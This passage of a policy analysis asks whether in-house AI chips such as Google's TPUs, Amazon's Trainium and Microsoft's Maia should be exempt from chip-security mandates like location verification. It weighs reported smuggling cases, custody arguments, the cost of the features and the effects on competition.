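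On the next earnings call, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, saw a "real chance" of such sales, according to Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026). By October 29, he had told investors that Amazon expected "a very significant business selling chips externally" and would start in late 2027, as Ehsan reported in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026). He did not name a buyer, a price or a volume.

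Amazon has since begun preparing to sell Trainium directly to customers. According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), its engineers are testing the chips in data centers that Amazon Web Services did not build and with different kinds of networking equipment. DeSantis has also brought back a former executive to work out a sales strategy. The first products will be complete systems for customers' own data centers.

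Amazon could still scale back its plan to sell Trainium chips. According to Ehsan's summary of Jassy's remarks, selling a chip brings in revenue as soon as it leaves Amazon's inventory, but renting it out can earn more over its life of five or six years. Because TSMC's capacity is limited, each Trainium that Amazon sells is also one it cannot rent to customers who are already waiting. Jassy expects to review the balance between sales and rentals "probably every year".

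If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, its main requirement is due at the end of 2027, just as the first Trainium systems should be leaving Amazon's possession. An exemption based on Trainium's situation today would therefore be out of date almost as soon as it took effect.

### Microsoft keeps Maia in its own data centers

Microsoft unveiled Maia 200, its current inference accelerator, in January 2026. According to IEEE ComSoc, the chip runs several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and supports Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It also supports Microsoft Foundry, a service other companies use to build applications on AI models.

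Outsiders therefore already use Maia indirectly. A company that calls a model through Foundry gets the model's answers and may not know or care which chip produced them. This falls just short of renting the chip, where the customer chooses the hardware and loads its own software.

Microsoft may soon rent its Maia chips to outside customers. As of September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly in talks to rent servers containing Microsoft's chips, and Microsoft was courting other large customers. But Microsoft has shown no public sign of planning to sell Maia for use in other companies' data centers. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy has claimed that only two companies have both a large cloud and a chip good enough to sell. Ehsan takes the company other than Amazon to be Google, which would exclude Microsoft, though Jassy is not an impartial judge of a competitor.

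### The degrees between captive and merchant

Chip arrangements range from "captive" to "merchant", depending on who owns the chip, whose building it is in, and who decides what it computes. The table shows how these questions are typically answered for six common arrangements, though a particular contract could differ.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chip | Who holds it | Who decides what runs on it | Example |
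|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | Designer | Designer | Designer | Google running Gemini on TPUs |
| Rental by the hour | Designer | Designer | Customer, within the designer's terms | Trainium through EC2 |
| Whole site reserved for one customer | Usually the designer | Designer or its contractor | Customer | Project Rainier comes close |
| Chip in another company's building | Designer, customer or a lender | The company that runs the building | Customer | TPUs that Fluidstack helps deliver to Anthropic |
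| Joint venture | The venture, or a partner that leases chips to it | The venture or its data-center operator | The venture's customers | Google and Blackstone |
| Outright sale | Customer | Customer, or a host it chooses | Customer | TPU systems in a trading firm's data center |

Project Rainier is a cluster of hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Amazon and Anthropic are working on across several American data centers. It shows that knowing who owns chips can reveal little about how they are used. Ehsan notes that Anthropic has reportedly pledged to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Formally, these are captive chips that Amazon rents out, but they would give one customer more computing power than Nowak expects Google to sell to all its buyers in 2028.

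Customers gain control over what runs on a chip when the rental starts. Physical custody passes when the chip moves into someone else's building, and ownership may pass last or not at all. Custody matters most for a rule against smuggling, and control over use matters most for a rule about dangerous AI. Ownership is the least informative for both purposes, yet an exemption for chips that are "not sold" would depend on it.

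TPUs are now in all or nearly all of the six rows. Trainium is in the first three and should reach the last in late 2027. Maia is in the first and may soon enter the second.

### One design, two legal statuses

If a government exempted any accelerator that its designer did not sell, a TPU 8t in Google's own data center could be exempt while an identical chip in a bank's data center was subject to the rule. This would be manageable for some features. For example, if location verification needed only software or firmware, Google could install it on each chip before delivery.

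A feature in the silicon would be harder, because Google and Amazon would have to decide whether to include it while designing the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs takes one to four years, but Amazon expects to reconsider each year how many chips to sell. Amazon would therefore have to build the feature into every Trainium, or pay for two versions and guess how many of each to order. The first option looks more likely, and it would erase much of the benefit of the exemption. Similarly, if Google sold retired TPUs second-hand, they would come under the rule years after anyone could add hardware to them.

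Leases would open a wider gap. The rule would apply if a trading firm bought 1,000 TPUs for its own data center. But if the firm leased them for five years, which by Jassy's figures is most of a chip's working life, Google would remain the owner and the chips would stay exempt. The firm would hold the chips and decide what ran on them in either case. A lease offers some protection, because Google would want its property back and could reserve a right to inspect it. That protection depends entirely on the contract, and the exemption as worded would not require it.

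With a joint venture, the result would depend on how the rule treated related companies. If Google transferred TPUs to a venture with Blackstone in return for payment, that would normally be a sale. But if Google's stake were large enough for the rule to count the venture as part of Google, the transfer would be internal, and the venture could then lease the chips to its own customers without any sale. There would also be no sale if Google kept the chips and leased them to the venture.

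The test can also deny the exemption to chips that never leave their designer's custody. If Google financed its TPUs by selling them to a special-purpose vehicle and leasing them back, the chips would lose the exemption because Google had sold them, even if they stayed in the same racks under the same guards.

Companies would not restructure large contracts to avoid a trivial cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price of a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000, according to TechSpot, so a feature that cost $50 would add at most 0.25%. A requirement that delayed deliveries by months would be a much stronger incentive. Google already uses leases and joint ventures to finance TPUs, and those deals might happen to keep the exemption without any restructuring.

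If the exemption covered every chip that its designer did not sell, Nvidia could use the same gap by leasing GPUs to neoclouds. To prevent this, legislators would have to limit the exemption to chips in the designer's own data centers, so it would depend on who holds a chip instead of whether it was sold. The Chip Security Act mostly avoids the problem because it applies when a chip moves abroad, whether or not anyone has bought it.

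## Does a lower risk of diversion justify lighter treatment?

A lower risk of diversion justifies lighter treatment under a rule against smuggling. But that risk depends on who holds a chip and very little on who designed it, and a hyperscaler guards its Nvidia GPUs the same way it guards its own accelerators. Diversion is mostly irrelevant to a rule about how much computing goes into an AI model, because the companies with the most secure chips are among those the government wants to check.

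### The argument from custody

Smugglers mostly get AI chips by buying them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that each sale on a chip's way to its user creates an opportunity for smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

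A TPU that goes straight from a contract manufacturer to a Google data center never has an outside buyer, so a shell company cannot buy it. A smuggler would have to bribe employees or steal racks from a guarded building. Google would probably notice missing chips soon, because it earns money from running them. A location check on that TPU would almost always confirm what Google already knew.

Enforcement is also underfunded. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges that even this would not fully close the gap in its resources. An inspector who spends a week checking a hyperscaler's TPUs cannot spend that week checking a distributor in Kuala Lumpur. This is the best argument for an exemption, and it holds even if Google is no more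 honest than other companies.

### The known cases

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers moved 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Those chips have about as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the diversion alleged in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10%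 to 80% plausible.

Trade statistics also point to a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The table lists four of the main American prosecutions and one in Taiwan. It draws on Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026), EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) and, for the Earthmade case, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Courts have yet to test many of the allegations.

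| Case | Alleged scale | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro co-founder, former manager and broker | $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth reached China | Sales to a front company in Southeast Asia, which forwarded the servers |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | False paperwork and shipment through Malaysia |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of GPUs, including attempted exports | Purchases by a shell company and false labels |
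| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 GPUs, and an attempt to ship 50 H200s | Purchases by a supposed real-estate company and shipment through Malaysia and Thailand |
| Nine people in Taiwan | 130 servers with B300 GPUs, of which 74 entered China | Illegal sales by a group that included an Nvidia manager |

The broker in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty in November 2026, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

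All five cases involve Nvidia hardware, as do the dealings of all 12 alleged actors in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, which overlaps with the table. None involves a TPU, Trainium or Maia chip, and all the known diversion went through middlemen.

The absence of captive chips from the list is weaker support for an exemption than it looks, because AMD sells accelerators on the open market and none of its chips appears there either. Smugglers deal in what Chinese buyers want, which is mostly Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The listings for GPU servers that gave a stock figure offered about 1,200 GPUs on average (CNAS 2025). A stolen TPU would be harder to sell, because most buyers would have to adapt their software to it. Weak demand therefore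 probably explains part of why captive chips are missing from the list, and that demand could grow as Google sells more TPUs.

### Custody matters more than design

A better test is to compare chips of the same design held by different buyers. According to Epoch AI, around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from five hyperscalers: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Smugglers want these same GPUs, but none of the alleged actors in the list of diversion cases is a hyperscaler.

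Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that hyperscalers own more than half of the total. If none of the smuggled chips came from hyperscalers, a rough calculation puts the smuggled share of everyone else's computing power at more than 6%. Known diversion from hyperscalers is about zero for both GPUs and in-house chips.

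This supports the argument from custody but weakens the case for applying it only to captive chips. If secure custody is a reason to exempt the TPUs in Google's data center in Finland, it is an equally good reason to exempt any Nvidia GPUs there.

Captive chips may still be slightly safer from diversion before they reach the data center. The Supermicro case began at a server maker, and a hyperscaler's GPUs can pass through one too. But a chip designer's own staff can also divert chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "central figure" in their case, the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. An integrated cloud that starts selling its chips will need sales staff, who will have similar opportunities to divert them.

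### Whether a neocloud could show the same custody

Running a cloud business does not guarantee that a company will keep its chips secure. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. It is unclear where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

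A US address does not rule out diversion either. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. The attestation option in the Chip Security Act gives weight to a company's US headquarters, which is at best a rough proxy for control of its chips.

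These cases also suggest that a careful neocloud could show it still has its chips through a count that matches its import records. A count exposed the gap at Megaspeed, but counts like this have to be hard to fake. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that the broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a government inspection.

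A dummy server cannot sign a cryptographic challenge, so a timed location check would probably have exposed the dummy. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues had compared five kinds of method and judged that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judged inventory software and video inspections not secure enough. By that standard, a hyperscaler's attestation would be weak evidence of custody if it relied only on the company's own inventory software.

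Avellar discusses a system in which BIS would accredit independent auditors to carry out such checks. It does not exist yet, but it would let a neocloud in Malaysia prove custody on the same terms as Google. The neocloud might still be somewhat riskier, because a small, young company is more likely to fail, and its creditors could then sell the chips. That could justify more frequent checks on financially weak operators, whichever chips they use.

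### If the purpose is to stop diversion abroad

If a rule aims to prevent diversion, companies can have different duties and still meet the test of equal burden per unit of risk. A company that proves it controls its chips could reasonably face fewer checks than a distributor. An exemption for captive chips would fail this test because it would treat a TPU differently from the GPU beside it, even though the risk is almost the same. It would also remove the duty entirely, although chips can leave their designer's custody when the designer repairs, retires or sells them. A simple record of these events would cost little and would show when a chip needed closer attention.

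Secure custody also serves only part of the purpose of export controls. Avellar distinguishes checking where a chip is from checking who uses it and for what. Secure custody does not stop a Chinese company from renting TPUs over the internet, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not count such rentals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by people in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. A lower risk of diversion clearly would not justify exempting captive chips from customer checks, because renting a TPU to the wrong customer is no safer than renting that customer an equally powerful GPU.

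### If the purpose is to limit large training runs at home

A government might also want to know about very large training runs in its own country, or to restrict them. Ansari describes two rules with similar aims. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training above a higher threshold, which O'Gara and colleagues give as 10²⁶ operations. Another order revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Requiring accelerators to carry meters could provide one.

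The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where a company can carry out an enormous training run without exporting a chip. The risk in this case therefore has little to do with smuggling. The companies to check are those that train the largest models and those that own the data centers where training happens, and Google does both.

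Under the exemption, Google could complete a frontier-scale training run in its own buildings without any metering. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. If Google used 100,000 TPUs that each matched the H100's 989 trillion operations per second, and they averaged 40% of that speed, they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and pass 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

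The exemption would also let other developers avoid the rule. A developer that rents computing power could move its largest runs from metered GPUs to unmetered TPUs or Trainium chips. More of the runs that the government wanted to see would then take place on exempt chips.

A hyperscaler could reply that the government can check on it by other means. Ansari thinks cloud companies' billing and hardware records could be used for this today. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work, and did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in one set of tests, though nobody has systematically tested it against companies that disguise their training. These methods are promising, but they would work equally on a hyperscaler's Nvidia GPUs, so they do not support special treatment for its own chips.

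The arguments for lighter treatment are more convincing when the cloud company and the AI developer are separate. The 2023 executive order assumed that cloud companies could report reliably on their customers, but Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so it would be reporting on itself. In that case, its close control of the chips makes an outside check more useful.

Unequal duties could pass the test here if they depended on the size of the training run, because that would spare startups and university researchers, who pose less risk. Exempting captive chips would fail by a wide margin because it would come close to doing the opposite.

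### If the purpose is to verify an international agreement

If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used in any one training run, each would want proof that the other's companies were complying. O'Gara and colleagues warn that without such proof, those who suspect their rivals of cheating may race ahead themselves.

Secure custody could make this problem worse. Google and the US government both want to keep TPUs away from smugglers under export controls. But under a treaty, a chip's owner might want to cheat and its government might help, and a guarded building closed to outsiders would be a good place to do it. Ansari therefore favors tamper evidence that inspectors can check, since tamper-proof hardware is probably unattainable.

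Any exemption would probably also have to be mutual. If the United States exempted TPUs, Trainium and Maia, China could demand the same for accelerators its companies design for their own use. Each side would then be unable to check some of the other's largest AI supercomputers. Under almost any agreement of this kind, lighter duties for captive chips would fail the test of equal burden per unit of risk, although both sides might reasonably agree to ignore small clusters of any chip.

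Exempting captive chips from a domestic rule could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Ansari finds that the features a treaty would need most, such as secure metering, are among the least developed. If captive chips were exempt during the years it will take to develop these features, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have little reason to prepare their chip designs for them. Avellar sees export-control checks as a chance to test methods that could support a future agreement, and an exemption would leave captive chips out of those tests.

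## How large is the cost that an exempt chip would avoid?

Exempting a chip would save very little if the rule required only a software location check. For a company that makes a million chips or more, the saving would be a fraction of 1% of the chip's price. Features built into hardware could cost several percent, but the available figures are estimates and simulations. A startup would pay more per chip than Nvidia or Google because it would spread the engineering cost over fewer chips.

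### What goes into the cost

A governance feature can cost a chip designer money in five ways. Engineers have to develop and test it, and someone has to run it for as long as the chip is in use. It may take up some of the chip's computing power or delay the launch. Some buyers may also distrust it and order fewer chips. A simple formula combines these costs:

Burden per chip = (one-time cost ÷ chips sold) + running cost + value of lost performance and sales

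The cost of delay should be counted with lost sales, because a chip that reaches the market late sells for less or loses orders to a rival. In-house chips aren't sold, so the estimate uses the number made instead of the number sold.

The following illustrative example assumes a one-time cost of $40 million and a price of $30,000 per chip. That price is in line with Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which puts chip prices at tens of thousands of dollars.

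| Designer | Number of chips | One-time cost per chip | Share of a $30,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large merchant designer | 4 million | $10 | 0.03% |
| Integrated cloud | 1 million | $40 | 0.13% |
| Startup | 20,000 | $2,000 | 6.7% |

The startup pays 200 times as much per chip as the large merchant designer. This cost could use up much of the discount the startup needs to offer to win customers from Nvidia.

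An exemption for captive chips would hardly change the startup's position. It would save the integrated cloud $40 per chip, so the startup's disadvantage against that company would grow from $1,960 to $2,000. When the cost is fixed, almost all of this disadvantage comes from the startup's size and would remain even if the rule covered every chip.

An exemption matters most for features that slow every chip. If a feature uses 3% of a chip's computing power, and buyers pay in proportion to performance, every designer loses the same amount, about $900 on a $30,000 chip. The large merchant designer's cost per chip rises from $10 to $910, and the startup's from $2,000 to $2,900. An integrated cloud would pay $940 per chip under a uniform rule and nothing under an exemption.

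### Software location checks

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar, citing the same report, gives a larger total of under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, which time the chips' replies. The lower figure presumably assumes a much smaller server network.

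Over five years, Avellar's figures add up to between $13.5 million and $63.5 million, so the example's $40 million is plausible. A designer that sold 4 million chips in that time would pay $3 to $16 per chip. A startup that sold 20,000 would pay $675 to $3,175 per chip, or 2% to 11% of a $30,000 price.

Most of the startup's bill is for servers, but it might not need its own. A landmark server times a chip's reply in the same way regardless of who designed the chip, so several companies could share a network and pay according to how many chips they have. The startup's main fixed cost would then be the firmware, at $50 per chip or less.

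These low estimates apply only to chips that already have the necessary hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, because its chips can already communicate with a landmark server. But support varies even among Nvidia's chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's tracking tool relies on signed reports from the chip, which only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support. Researchers have built a rudimentary timing check on the older H100, though.

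A startup whose chip has no secure place for a secret key would have to change the silicon. It might avoid this with the method in Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, which identifies a GPU by distinctive characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Tee and Happel designed it to defeat owners who extract the key, rather than for chips that lack one.

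The cost also depends on how skilled a smuggler the government wants to catch. Voltgrid News reports that a timing check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. But a smuggler with very fast network links could make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. Avellar suggests denser server networks near high-risk countries as one defense, which would raise the running cost. A timing check also cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, so companies would still have to pay for shipping records and other checks on chips in transit.

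### Timing checks compared with inspections

The most extensive cost comparison comes from Feldgoise and his colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise told Tavenner that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they estimated the cost of timing checks and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario.

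That is strong evidence that the ranking does not depend on one convenient assumption, but it is weaker than 10 million independent tests would be, because every scenario comes from the same model. The ranking also does not show whether either method is cheap, since the better of the two can still be expensive.

Timing checks probably do well because, once the servers are running, one more check costs almost nothing, while every inspection takes people's time. But a startup with 20,000 chips at five sites might spend less on a few inspections a year than on its own server network, even if the network would find more diverted chips per dollar across the whole industry. The CSET researchers recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first let companies use any method that meets their standards, as both timing checks and inspections do. That would let the startup choose inspections,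 whereas the Chip Security Act leaves the choice to the Commerce Department.

Another low-cost option is to have owners send in randomly chosen chips at short notice. In the system Avellar describes, BIS picks the serial numbers and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Data centers already swap out faulty chips. One American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year, and random requests would add only a small fraction to that work. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so the government would bear much of the cost. Avellar rates this method as highly effective, but the CSET researchers judged mail-in inspections not secure enough.

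### Industry's claims about feasibility

Chip companies' trade groups say the tracking technology is not ready. In March 2026, while campaigning against the Chip Security Act, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia belongs to that association, but its own engineers may be more confident. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia has publicly called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop",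 according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Trade associations have also argued that developers should first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool now provides some of that evidence. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which suggests that a basic check is feasible. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free, but its price is a poor guide to the cost of the check, because a company that sells chips for tens of thousands of dollars can afford to give away the software.

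A more practical objection is that many data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so a landmark server cannot reach the chips there. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill also allows on-site audits and attestations. This makes compliance possible, but a merchant designer with many air-gapped customers would have to organize more visits than one whose customers are online.

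Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the bill accepts periodic checks, which are less demanding. The article also argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, but it makes a location check less useful without adding to its cost.

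### Features built into hardware

Commerce could later require stronger features, which would be harder to build. The table shows the available figures for hardware features and how far development has progressed. The throttling figure comes from *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), and the other figures come from Petrie and Aarne or are derived from theirs.

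| Feature | Maturity | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a chip's data links, so that a monitor can control which chips work together | The H100 can already encrypt its link to the host computer | About 0.5%, 3% or 11% of computing power, depending on which link |
| A separate processor that meters work and rechecks some of it | Existing processor designs could meet basic requirements | About 0.5% of a Blackwell chip's computing power to recheck one of its 192 cores |
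| An enclosure that detects tampering and disables the chip | On sale for small security processors, but needs adapting for AI accelerators | Not measured |
| Circuits that slow a chip down on command | Simulated only | At most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits per mechanism |

The encryption figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with neighboring GPUs, so encrypting that traffic would take 6.75 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3% of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ the chip can perform. Encrypting the traffic between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%, because more than three times as much data moves between them. Dedicated encryption circuits could lower these figures.

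Secure enclosures are hard to price because the chips inside produce a lot of heat and sometimes need repairs. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under a US government standard for physical security, and nobody has publicly broken them. But those devices don't have to get rid of the 1,200 watts of heat that a single Nvidia B200 can produce. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one around each chip, but for security, staff should ideally never open it, even to replace a faulty part.

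At the supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would lose one or two over five years. Two spares would add about 3% to the number of chips. If encryption between GPUs took another 3% and metering 0.5%, the total would be about 6%, or roughly $1,900 on a $30,000 chip. This calculation is illustrative and leaves out the cost of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would regard a cost increase of 1–2% as significant in ordinary circumstances, and an increase of 5% as significant if regulations required the feature. The total for a full set of hardware features would be slightly above that 5%.

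Some of these features would probably cost more on in-house chips. Google connects its TPUs in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others, so it is harder to seal a rack with spare chips inside than it is with Nvidia's 72-GPU system. Hyperscalers also have their own network hardware and protocols. Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising place for a monitor, but expect replacing this custom equipment to be costly. Google and Amazon could therefore gain much more from an exemption at this stage than from one that covered only software checks.

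Throttling a chip appears to require little added circuitry. Ma and Forzani modeled an Nvidia A100 and tested ways to restrict its access to memory. The most effective restriction cut performance by 80% when one-eighth of the normal resource was available. They kept the added circuitry small by reusing mechanisms that chip designers already understand. But they did not build a chip, and they left open how a system would decide when to slow one down. A secure way to send the command could well cost more than the circuits that carry it out.

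### Delay

If a rule gave designers too little notice, the resulting launch delay could cost more than the feature itself. If a chip loses its value evenly over a five-year working life, launching it three months late would cost 5% of that value, or $1,500 on a $30,000 chip. That is more than 90 times the highest per-chip estimate above for a software location check on 4 million chips.

Software requirements are unlikely to delay sales, because a designer can add the software after the chip has gone on sale. Changes to the silicon could delay them, since they can take years. If a rule took effect before those changes were ready, it could force a merchant designer to hold back a finished product from foreign buyers. A startup with only one product would be especially vulnerable, because it would have nothing else to sell in the meantime.

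### Sales lost to distrust

Distrust is potentially the largest cost and the least certain. The best-known case is from China. Around the end of July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia says its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

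When Beijing summoned Nvidia, the Chip Security Act was a two-month-old bill, and no law required the H20 to carry a tracking feature. The proposal alone was enough to raise suspicion about a chip it had not affected. Once suspicion spreads like this, a designer cannot fully avoid it by leaving the feature out of one product.

The episode doesn't show how many sales a chipmaker would lose by adding a tracking feature. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had nonetheless each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. These buyers evidently wanted the chips, and their government held back the rest. It may have done so partly for fear of backdoors, but it also wants China's own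 chip designers to grow.

Buyers in Malaysia, France or the Gulf would be a better guide, but there seems to be no published survey or sales data on how they would react to a location check. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, says tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". That is plausible, but the council gives no estimate of the effect. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence from neoclouds outside the United States may soon provide some evidence. Nvidia probably did not expect to lose many customers when it made that decision, though it was also under heavy pressure from Congress. It has not announced a start date or what will happen to neoclouds that refuse.

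A lost buyer also costs less during a shortage. IFP notes that the H200s made for China compete for manufacturing capacity with newer chips, for which American hyperscalers face growing order backlogs. If a foreign customer cancels, Nvidia can probably sell to someone else instead. Suppose a feature drives away 2% of buyers and the profit on each chip is $20,000. The loss averages $400 for every chip Nvidia makes if it resells none of the chips those buyers would have bought, and $40 if it resells nine out of ten at the same profit. The loss would be closer to $400 for a startup without a queue of customers, and for Nvidia if the shortage ended.

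Supporters of the bill think it could even increase sales. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that smuggling helped push the United States to extend some form of restriction to all but 18 countries in 2025, which cost American companies business. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports to trusted partners. Sales would rise only if Commerce relaxed its licensing for chips that carry the check. If it did, the feature would be worth paying for, and a designer might not want an exemption.

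Even under a uniform rule, captive chips would largely avoid losing business to distrust, so merchant designers would still face the greater risk of lost sales. A bank that rents TPUs in Finland never owns them, and a location check would reveal only where Google's data center is. A foreign company that buys Nvidia GPUs, however, would have the check running on its own equipment. This difference in risk would shrink for features that can slow or stop a chip, because the bank would care whether someone outside Google could interrupt its work.

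## Would the exemption shift computing power to integrated clouds?

The exemption would probably shift some computing power to integrated clouds, but very little if the mandate required only a software location check. Nvidia could easily absorb that cost, and TPUs already undercut its chips by far more. A mandate that added 5% or more to a chip's price would matter. It would mainly help Google, the only hyperscaler that gets most of its computing power from its own chips, and hurt companies that can use only merchant chips.

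### From the cost of a chip to the price of computing

Suppose a governance feature costs Nvidia $1,500 on a $30,000 GPU, or 5% of the price. Nvidia can accept a smaller profit, charge more, or do some of each. If it charges more, Amazon can respond by installing more Trainium chips and fewer GPUs. CoreWeave has no chip of its own, so it has to raise its rental prices or earn less. If it raises them, some of its customers may move to Amazon or Google, whose costs for Trainium and TPUs have not changed.

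Rents would rise by a smaller percentage than chip prices, because a data center also pays for its building, power, networks and staff. If accelerators make up 60% of the cost of computing, the increase is:

Increase in the cost of computing = 60% × burden as a share of the chip's price × share of the burden passed on

The table applies this to three burdens. The last column shows how Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, would change if Nvidia passed on none of the burden. It starts from the 74.8% Nvidia reported for the quarter ending October 25, 2026.

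| Burden, as a share of the chip's price | Increase in the cost of computing if Nvidia passes on everything | Increase if Nvidia passes on half | Nvidia's gross margin if it passes on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 73.8% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| 15% | 9% | 4.5% | 59.8% |

For a large designer, a software location check would cost well under 1% of the chip's price. A full set of hardware features might cost slightly more than 5%. The burden would reach 15% only under a more costly rule, such as one that delayed a new chip by nine months.

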